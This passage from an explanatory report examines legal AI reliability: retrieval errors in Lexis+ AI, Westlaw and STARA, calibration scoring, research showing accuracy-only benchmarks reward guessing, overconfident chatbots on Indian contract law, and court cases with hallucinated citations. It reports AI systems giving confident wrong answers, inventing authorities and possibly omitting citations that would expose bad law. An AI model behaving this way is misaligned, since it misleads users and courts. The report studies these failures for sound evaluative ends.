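Lexis+ AI hallucinated on only about 34 questions, so its 6% is two answers. The vendors also don't reveal which passages reach the model, so the causes are educated guesses. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that Lexis+ AI mainly needed better search, while Westlaw's product often had suitable documents but misread them. Stronger models have probably reduced misreading more than search failures.

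A retrieval tool cannot find a rule that is outside the collection it searches. In the fifty-state test, STARA searched only statutes. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on whether people can look for part-time work while drawing benefits is in regulations or official guidance, so STARA could not find it. A tool limited to statutes would also miss many details of Colorado's new AI act, because they will be in the attorney general's rules.

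Retrieval can miss relevant law. STARA overlooked 69 provisions that were in the official survey, 24 of them on two questions. On one of these, about coverage of nonprofit organisations, states' wording varies widely, and the keyword filter discarded some provisions before the model could read them. Retrieval can also return the wrong law because its wording is similar. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Searches for AI statutes are prone to both errors. For example, Colorado's draft rules use the term "automated decision-making technology", so a search for the EU's term "high-risk AI system" might miss them.

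In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI stated that courts judge abortion restrictions by whether they impose an "undue burden", a standard the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The tool cited a real decision that no court had overturned, but it relied on a passage describing an older case that the Supreme Court had overturned. Checking whether the cited decision was still good law would therefore not have revealed the error.

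Current statutes can also contain expired rules. STARA's output included the claim that Michigan calculates benefits from a worker's weekly wage, which is true only for benefit years that began before October 2000. Michigan has kept the old formula in its code as a historical rule. As-of filtering would not remove it because the section that contains it is still in force, so the model has to identify the date limit from the text.

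Favouring newer documents does not ensure that a tool finds current law, because a recent document may describe older rules. Prior and colleagues mention that language models prefer passages with newer dates. This preference would help a tool find the AI Omnibus instead of the 2024 Act, but it would also favour recent commentary that still gives the old rules. As-of filtering can sort versions of a statute, but it can't sort commentary, which has no official period of validity.

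**Models can misread the right text.** Colorado and the federal government define an employer for unemployment insurance in nearly the same words. Both count anyone who employed at least one person on 20 days, each in a different week. Hariri and Ho found that Gemini reported a difference that doesn't exist, giving Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks. When asked which states may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly included 20 states, in some cases because it mistook a law on deducting child support for one on food stamps.

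A model can also describe a rule accurately but omit that a court later struck it down or blocked it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as though it applied, while citing the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck it down. A model would make the same mistake with Colorado's first AI act if it listed the act's duties as though they applied, while citing the order that blocked enforcement.

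A tool can get everything else right and still cite a source that does not support its claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The defender said the answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not match the tools' descriptions of them. This is one lawyer's experience, though it matches what the graders found in 2024.

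Some tools may make reliance on overruled cases harder to spot by removing the citations to them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. They suspect that it generated the sentence first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database marks as bad law.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a citation counts only if the source supports the specific claim for the relevant place, date and court. Software that only checks whether a cited case exists would miss most of the errors above. It would also have passed the brief in *U.S. v. Farris*, which a lawyer's staff prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found that the brief cited real authorities but included some quotations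 that were not real.

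## Whether models know when they may be wrong

Every system in the tests so far made mistakes, including those that received the official text. Users can cope with some errors if they know which answers to check. A model's confidence would help them if it were lower for wrong answers than for right ones. None of the studies below tested whether this is true for AI law.

### Scoring a model's confidence

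Researchers can test a model's calibration by asking it for a confidence level with each answer. The Brier score then reduces the results to one number, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25.

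Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about the AI Act, gives 95% confidence each time and gets seven right. Each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. Its Brier score is the average, (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% every time. If it had given 70% confidence each time, its score would have been (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

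When a model gives every answer the same confidence p and gets a share a of them right, the formula simplifies to:

Brier score = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is the penalty for over- or underconfidence, here (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625. The second part, 0.21, remains even if the chatbot is perfectly calibrated. To score below 0.21 with the same ten answers, the chatbot would have to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gave 90% to the seven right answers and 30% to the three wrong ones, its score would be 0.034. Those confidence levels would also be far more useful to a company than a uniform 70%, which is well calibrated but doesn't show which three answers to check.

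### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models guess partly because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, scores 0.1 points on average. Developers who choose between models by their scores will tend to choose the ones that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

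They propose to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" costs nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model trained until spring 2026 assigns a 60% probability to the CV-screening company's deadline still being 2 August 2026. The table compares its expected score for giving that date with the expected score of a model that assigns 95%.

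| Penalty for a mistake | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, the less certain model should abstain. A high penalty suits a company setting its compliance budget, but a student who wants a first idea of the rules may prefer a guess.

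*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When only accuracy counted, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a change that made the model more reliable. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

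Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned a penalty of 1, while its ordinary answers would have scored 0.05 under the same penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Someone who tells a chatbot to answer only if it is 90% sure will probably get fewer wrong answers, but can't rely on it to keep to that threshold.

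The experiment shows that accuracy scores reward guessing. It doesn't show how much of current models' overconfidence comes from such scoring, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them. The questions also tested general knowledge, not law.

Legal tests can create the same incentive to guess, as the EU AI Act competition did when it failed every answer of "not necessarily" to two questions. A search engine does not remove this incentive because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a guess still scores higher than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

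Their work also includes a theory of how models come to invent facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This may apply to obscure details of AI law, but the AI Act's main deadlines appear on many pages. The problem with those deadlines is that the pages disagree, and the theory assumes training data without errors.

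### Confident errors about Indian contract law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 60 short cases on Indian contract law and asked each how confident it was in its answers. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Perplexity, and Meta AI on WhatsApp in early 2026. The last ten cases were mainly about a 2018 reform of specific performance, a court order that makes someone carry out a contract instead of just paying damages. Judges used to have discretion over whether to grant these orders, but since the reform they must grant them, with some exceptions.

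For each case, the chatbots had to give a verdict, the statute it rested on and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The main measure was the high-confidence error rate:

high-confidence error rate = (wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or 10) / (all cases)

| Cases | Subject | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Offer and acceptance | 10 right | 9 | 8 |
| 11–20 | Capacity and consent | 10 | 8 | 8 |
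| 21–30 | Consideration and lawful purpose | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 31–40 | Discharge and restitution | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 41–50 | Damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 51–60 | Specific performance and the 2018 reform | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| All 60 | | 88.3% | 76.7% | 68.3% |
| High-confidence errors | | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

These rates combine how often a chatbot was wrong with how confident it was when wrong. Meta AI made 19 mistakes and gave a confidence of 9 or 10 for all of them, so its scores gave users no warning that those answers were wrong. Perplexity was that confident in 9 of its 14 mistakes, even though it searches the web before it answers. ChatGPT was that confident in 4 of its 7.

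The measure leaves out how confident the chatbots were when they were right, and John and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test calibration. The chatbots' average confidence can still be roughly compared with their accuracy. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10. If that means 91%, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 23 percentage points, compared with about 11 for Perplexity and 6 for ChatGPT.

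Meta AI's confidence scores may not have reflected any estimate of its accuracy. After the last case, it produced 30 more that nobody had asked for, each with a verdict, an invented legal authority and a high confidence score. This suggests it was filling in the number as part of the format.

The prompt probably raised the chatbots' confidence scores, a possibility John and colleagues acknowledge. It told each chatbot to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give a "definitive verdict". But the prompt can't fully explain the high scores, because a chatbot could have given a firm verdict and still rated its confidence at 4.

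John and colleagues' explanation for the errors is weaker than their evidence of overconfidence. They describe a sharp drop in accuracy on the 2018 reform and attribute it to "precedent overfitting", in which the many judgments from before the reform outweigh the newer statute. But accuracy declined gradually over the six groups, and each chatbot got only one more case wrong in the last group than in the group before. Ten cases is also a very small sample, so a score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 20% to 80%. One of the ten is a control case on a different rule, which leaves even less evidence.

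Neither of the two errors described in detail clearly fits the explanation that models repeat outdated rules. In one case, a buyer arranged a substitute for a broken contract and wanted the seller to pay for it. The reformed law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity gave a seven-day period that appears in neither the reformed law nor the old one.

The other error concerned whether the reform applies to contracts signed before it. India's Supreme Court decided in 2022 that it does not, then recalled that judgment in 2024, which left the question open. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave a confidence of 10. If it relied on the 2022 judgment, its source was out of date but four years newer than the reform. John and colleagues present precedent overfitting as a hypothesis because they could not see the chatbots' training data or Perplexity's search results.

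### Do users check confident answers?

In the second part of the study, John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% had at least occasionally come across a case citation invented by an AI tool. Most (82%) knew that submitting one to a court could amount to contempt, but 71% had received no formal training in using AI ethically. Just over half cross-checked AI answers only "sometimes".

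Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make students more careful, but the reverse is just as plausible, since students who check more will find more invented citations. The survey was done only once, so it can't separate these explanations. The sample was also not random, and people tend to overstate their good habits.

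A useful check of an answer about AI law also has to include the date of the text, because a model can cite a real article and still give an outdated deadline.

### When chatbots advise, warn or refer

Chatbots rarely give users a confidence percentage and are more likely to refuse, add a warning or suggest a lawyer. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) examined how often 23 models released since 2023 respond in these ways. In the United States, anyone may give general legal information, but in most situations only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's case. The team collected 65 court cases in which someone without a licence was accused of doing so, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and bankruptcy. It rewrote each one as a conversation in which a user describes the problem and makes three requests.

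In one conversation, a couple in Ohio who are behind on their mortgage ask a chatbot which documents to file in court, then ask it to write them, and then to suggest legal authorities to cite. An answer that explains how foreclosure works counts as information, and one that recommends a particular filing counts as advice. A language model sorted all 26,910 responses this way. Its labels matched those of the human reviewers only moderately well (kappa of about 0.6), so the percentages are approximate.

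The models gave legal advice in 58.4% of responses. They mentioned a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81.0%, but firmly told the user to consult one in only 61.5%. Google's small Gemma 2 model made some kind of referral in 96.0% of responses, while OpenAI's "chat-latest" did so in 38.8%. Newer models gave significantly more advice. They also seemed to refer users to lawyers less often, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the paper's claim that referrals are decreasing is only weakly supported.

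Company policy appears to strongly affect how often models give legal advice. Claude Fable 5 gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic removed a warning against legal advice from its published principles between the two releases. The models differ in other ways, but if policy explains much of the gap, a refusal is weak evidence that the model was likely to be wrong.

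A suggestion to see a lawyer is likewise a useful warning only if it appears more often with bad answers than with good ones. Escher and colleagues did not grade all the answers for accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether it does. The suggestion also came with four out of five answers, so it could not distinguish many of them from the rest.

Referrals also became less frequent as conversations went on, falling between the first and second requests in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 points. In the Ohio example, the couple's second request is for a document to file in court, so a mistake in it could harm them more than one in the first answer. A chatbot may simply be avoiding repetition, but a user who returns to a long conversation could easily miss the only warning.

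Four lawyers read ten conversations each and found that the chatbots often didn't ask for the facts that the advice depended on. For instance, some never asked users who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, which clients tend not to mention. When homeowners wanted to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested ways to delay it, such as bankruptcy, without finding out whether a delay would help. Claude Fable 5 gave a user very specific steps, advice that one lawyer described as "worrying in its certainty".

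Some models do include clarifying questions, but too late. When a father facing deportation wanted a letter to the immigration judge, OpenAI's chat-latest wrote the whole letter first and followed it with questions about how old his children were and whether they lived with him. The samples were small and came from areas far from AI law, and the researchers used the models directly instead of through the consumer apps, which may have extra safeguards.

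### Three reasons to be unsure

A legal answer can be uncertain because the model may be out of date, the law is unsettled, or the user has left out a fact. Each reason calls for a different response, and a single confidence figure can't show which reason applies.

| Source of doubt | Example | What would resolve it | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date model | A model trained until March 2026 gets a question in December about the high-risk deadline | The current text in the Official Journal | Looks it up, or gives the date of its information |
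| Unsettled law | Whether a court will block Colorado's 2027 act | A ruling or a new law | Describes the dispute and what is certain despite it |
| Missing facts | Whether a CV-screening tool falls under the exemption for systems already on the market | The date of first sale, the customers and any later redesign | Asks, or gives an answer for each possibility |

Calibration is hardest when a model is out of date. If all of its training data gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline, that data supports high confidence in the date and doesn't show that legislators later changed it. Even if a developer found the model well calibrated on older questions, it would still be overconfident about anything amended since. This probably helps explain why ChatGPT-5.1 declined none of the German questions about new amendments.

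A model could correct for this by lowering its confidence to account for the time since its training cutoff. Suppose it is 95% confident that a deadline was right at the cutoff, and there is a 20% chance that legislators have changed it since. Its confidence that the deadline is still right should then be about 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. The 20% is invented, but a low figure would have been hard to defend for AI law in 2026.

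The Brier score needs a right answer to compare with, and unsettled law may not have one until a court decides. Researchers can instead give models credit for recognising the dispute. John and colleagues did this in the case about older contracts, where a chatbot failed if it presented the recalled judgment as current law.

The penalty scheme also doesn't handle missing facts well. Kalai and colleagues note that their framework does not cover questions whose answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. If asking the CV-screening company one question about its customers could settle the matter, "I don't know" would be a poor reply.

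### "Does the United States license frontier AI models?"

An answer about a recent executive order can be fairly certain in one part and uncertain in another. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on the security of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would review such models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a clause in section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

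Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public had no access to them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider release came after the administration approved it in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

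That article's title is one answer to the question. Its author, Adam Conner, made the same argument in October in the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) added that the government had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. The two articles represent one person's view, and the Center for American Progress is an advocacy organisation critical of the administration. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

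An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system unless an existing law supported it or Congress passed a new one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubted that export-control law fits what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic's models.

A chatbot that answers "no" gives the formal position correctly but could leave a developer unprepared for a blocked release. "Yes" is worse, because it implies a licence that a developer can apply for and rules for granting it. A well-calibrated answer in December 2026 might read:

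> No federal law creates a general licence for releasing frontier AI models, and the June 2026 executive order does not authorise one. In practice, the government has delayed or restricted releases. It used export controls against two Anthropic models in June, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Some analysts call this de facto licensing, and lawyers disagree about whether the government can legally enforce it. In October the government had still not published the details of its voluntary framework, so it is unclear which models are covered. If you plan to release a model, how capable is it, and who outside the United States will have access? Export controls may depend on both.

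The answer states the formal position and the two events firmly, and these are well documented. It attributes the word "licensing" to the people who use it and leaves the legal dispute open. From the date, the reader can tell that the framework may have become public since, and the closing question is about facts that only the developer can supply. A percentage would add little, because "80% no" could mean either that the chatbot might have missed a new statute or that a court might see the export controls as licensing.

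## Court cases and public incidents

Some people have put language models' answers into court filings and official documents, or offered them to the public as guidance. Judges and journalists have described some of the cases where this went wrong. Their accounts include consequences that a test can't measure, but few of the cases concern AI law.

The first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, came from New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research the reply. ChatGPT invented several court decisions, and a second lawyer signed the filing without reading any of the cases in it. Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cited cases. When the court ordered copies, Mata's lawyers sent excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel called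 the legal analysis in one of these opinions "gibberish". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the cases after others questioned them.

### Counting the cases since then

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions involving material hallucinated by AI. He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. A case can qualify even if the judge only gave a warning.

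The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin finds cases through tips, targeted searches and automated extraction. He says coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. In October about two-thirds of the cases were American.

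People who represent themselves account for more of the cases than lawyers do. The table combines three counts. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, took the American figures from the database's download. The second row covers 50 consecutive entries that Charlotin listed for 4 to 17 November 2025. The British figures come from *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a separate list by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) that also includes suspected and disputed cases.

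| Cases | Self-represented | Lawyers | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,492 US entries, October 2026 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) | About 20 |
| 50 entries from all countries, November 2025 | 29 (58%) | 19 (38%) | 2 (4%) |
| 100 UK entries, October 2026 | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The other two people in the middle row are a German court expert and a Colombian judge. The expert lost the whole fee, and a higher court quashed the judge's order because it contained false quotations.

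Charlotin also labels each case by type of error. The next table gives the labels for the same 50 entries and the simplest check that would expose each error. The counts total more than 50 because one filing can contain several errors.

| Error | Entries | Does the cited source exist? | Simplest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 39 | No | Search for the source |
| False quotation | 15 | Usually | Search the source for the words |
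| Real source misdescribed | 21 | Yes | Read the source |
| Outdated law | 2 | Yes | Compare versions and dates |

Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) analyzed 719 cases from the database and found a similar ranking, in which invented citations also ranked first. Most of the errors concern earlier court decisions. Only seven of the 50 entries include an error about a statute or another legal rule, the kind of information someone asking about the AI Act would need.

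### Invented sources

One case involving invented sources was a dispute over an AI law. Minnesota prohibits some deepfakes meant to hurt a political candidate or influence an election. Two people challenged the law as a violation of free speech and asked a federal court to block it while the case continued. The state's attorney general defended the law with declarations from two experts, including Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and misinformation.

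Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two academic articles that don't exist and named the wrong authors for a third. The challengers' lawyers noticed and asked the court to exclude it. Hancock admitted the errors, explained how they happened and stood by the substance of the declaration. The attorney general asked for permission to file a corrected version.

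In January 2025, the judge in *Kohls v. Ellison*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, excluded the testimony of Hancock, the state's expert. The judge accepted that the mistake was innocent and that Hancock's claims might still be accurate. But Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and the judge wrote that citing false sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". The judge also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results. The court still denied the motion to block the law, as Goldman describes in *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-“Deepfakes” Law*.

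South Africa's draft national AI policy also cited invented sources. The Cabinet approved the draft, and the communications department published it on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. The news outlet News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals the policy cited were fictitious, ITWeb reported. At least 10% of the academic references were invented, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026).

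South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft AI policy on 26 April because it cited invented sources. He called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026), so a model probably produced them, but this is not confirmed. Even if it did, the policy's proposals may not have come from one.

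The withdrawal also made the draft's status depend on the date. Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) recounts that Malatsi announced the withdrawal in a statement on X. The formal notice in the Government Gazette is dated 12 June, two days after the comment period would have ended. A chatbot trained on the April publication but not on the withdrawal could still describe the draft as South Africa's current proposal.

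### Real sources, wrongly described

In *United States v. Farris*, every source was real. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case in Kentucky and was appealing a sentence increase for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the trial court's documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel and generate a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it.

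The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". In the brief, they found three quotations that don't appear in the cited sources, one attributed to the federal sentencing guidelines and two to earlier decisions of the same court. They searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up of sources was unlikely.

The brief also misstated the holdings of the two earlier decisions. It claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed a longer sentence like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court did reverse such a sentence, but over how to count the people involved. The brief claimed there was no evidence of supervision, although the defendant in that case had conceded being a supervisor.

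Howe admitted the errors and took responsibility. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges cited the audit by Magesh and colleagues to warn that even tools from trusted legal publishers make mistakes.

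Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker, won't reveal that a real case has been cited for the wrong claim, and that a quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law. *Commit or Abstain?* reports a similar case after *Farris*, in October 2026, when another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

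### Wrong and outdated rules

New York City's business chatbot is the closest case to the CV-screening company's, because its users wanted to know what the law required of them. The city launched it in October 2023 on Microsoft's cloud platform. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), the city had promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

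Journalists from two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested New York City's MyCity chatbot in early 2024 with ordinary questions. The chatbot said that businesses could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal, and that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, and it said that shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020.

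The answer about cash may be an example of staleness, since it would probably have been right before 2020. But the chatbot could also have gotten the current rule wrong without having learned the older one, and the published answers don't show which happened. The other answers look like plain mistakes.

The city kept the chatbot online, and Mayor Eric Adams defended the decision. He conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas", according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The chatbot's page soon told users to double-check answers with the links provided and not to treat them as legal advice, as THE CITY's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reported. The city also corrected some of the chatbot's answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer.

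New York City's chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named closing it as a way to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). These reports describe test questions, so it is unclear how many businesses broke the law because of the chatbot, and a shop owner who followed its advice on cash might never have learned that the advice was wrong.

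The database contains clearer examples of outdated law. Both entries with that label in the November 2025 sample involve a repealed rule. In one, a lawyer in Colorado also cited four invented cases and misdescribed four others, and had to pay a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. In the other, a self-represented person before a Quebec tribunal also misquoted and misdescribed legal rules. These other errors may well have been what drew attention to the filings.

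### Why outdated law rarely enters the record

Suppose a lawyer in a 2028 dispute relies on Article 111(2) of the AI Act with its original cut-off date of 2 August 2026. The brief would pass the first three checks in the table of errors because the article exists, the quotation matches the text published in 2024, and the lawyer's summary of that text is accurate. A reader would find the mistake only by comparing the quotation with the version as amended in July 2026.

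Courts recognise fake cases and fake quotations more easily than misstatements of law from real cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The lexicographer Bryan Garner similarly calls *Mata* "the easy case" in retrospect, because a completely invented decision is simple to expose.

Even a judge who notices an outdated rule has little reason to mention AI. A made-up case immediately suggests a chatbot, but lawyers relied on repealed statutes long before chatbots existed. The judge can just apply the current law. Without a finding or at least a hint that a model was responsible, the decision doesn't qualify for the database.

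Most questions about AI law never reach a court. In litigation, opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find mistakes, but a company that asks a chatbot for its AI Act deadline has no opponent to check the answer. Courts have also had little occasion to see errors about the Act's high-risk duties or Colorado's new act, because neither applies yet.

So the two entries out of 50 don't show that outdated law is a rare error. In the German tests, models without search usually applied the wrong version of the law, but Prior and colleagues chose questions that an amendment had affected, so the two results can't be compared directly. How common outdated law is in real AI-assisted filings remains unknown.

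*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests whether AI can verify citations automatically. It takes its types of error from court cases about hallucinated citations, then inserts examples, such as an impossible page number or a case name paired with another case's reference, into real briefs. A test built this way realistically represents the errors courts have described, but it will give little weight to those they seldom describe.

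### Why the counts are not error rates

The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = N · e · d

The database gives only the product N × e × d. N is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, e is the share of those filings that contain an error the filer missed, and d is the share of those faulty filings that a court notices, links to AI and writes about.

Suppose people submit 100,000 AI-assisted filings in one year, 2% of them contain such an error, and courts record 5% of those, which gives 100 cases. If people submit 400,000 filings the next year, 1% contain an error, and courts record 10% of those, there are 400 cases. The number of recorded cases quadruples even though the tools and their users make errors half as often.

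These figures are invented, but real ones could follow the same pattern. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025, and 361 for 2026 by 12 October. The increase doesn't show that models got worse, because more lawyers were using AI and judges had learned to look for its mistakes.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 American cases in the database with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or one for every 41,000. Charlotin also considers the total small. The rate indicates how rarely courts record the problem, but it doesn't measure how likely an AI answer is to be wrong. Most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI, and Clio itself points out that the count includes only errors that someone caught.

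Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms may have less time and help for checking, but Pfefferkorn also says they dominate the profession, so they would make up much of the list even if every firm were equally careful. Lee similarly warns that the British figures don't show whether self-represented people make more mistakes than lawyers.

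The database also doesn't show which tool is safest. In most of its 587 American entries involving lawyers, the court didn't identify the tool. Courts name ChatGPT most often, in about 57 entries, but it is very widely used. Roughly 30 to 40 entries mention a product made for lawyers.

Quarterly case counts have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from before 2026, yet the database had only 719 entries in mid-December 2025. Some of the difference will be decisions from the last weeks of 2025, but Charlotin must have added many of the others months after the courts issued them.

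The kind of error may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If better tools mainly eliminate invented cases, the count of incidents will fall even if models cite outdated statutes as often as before.
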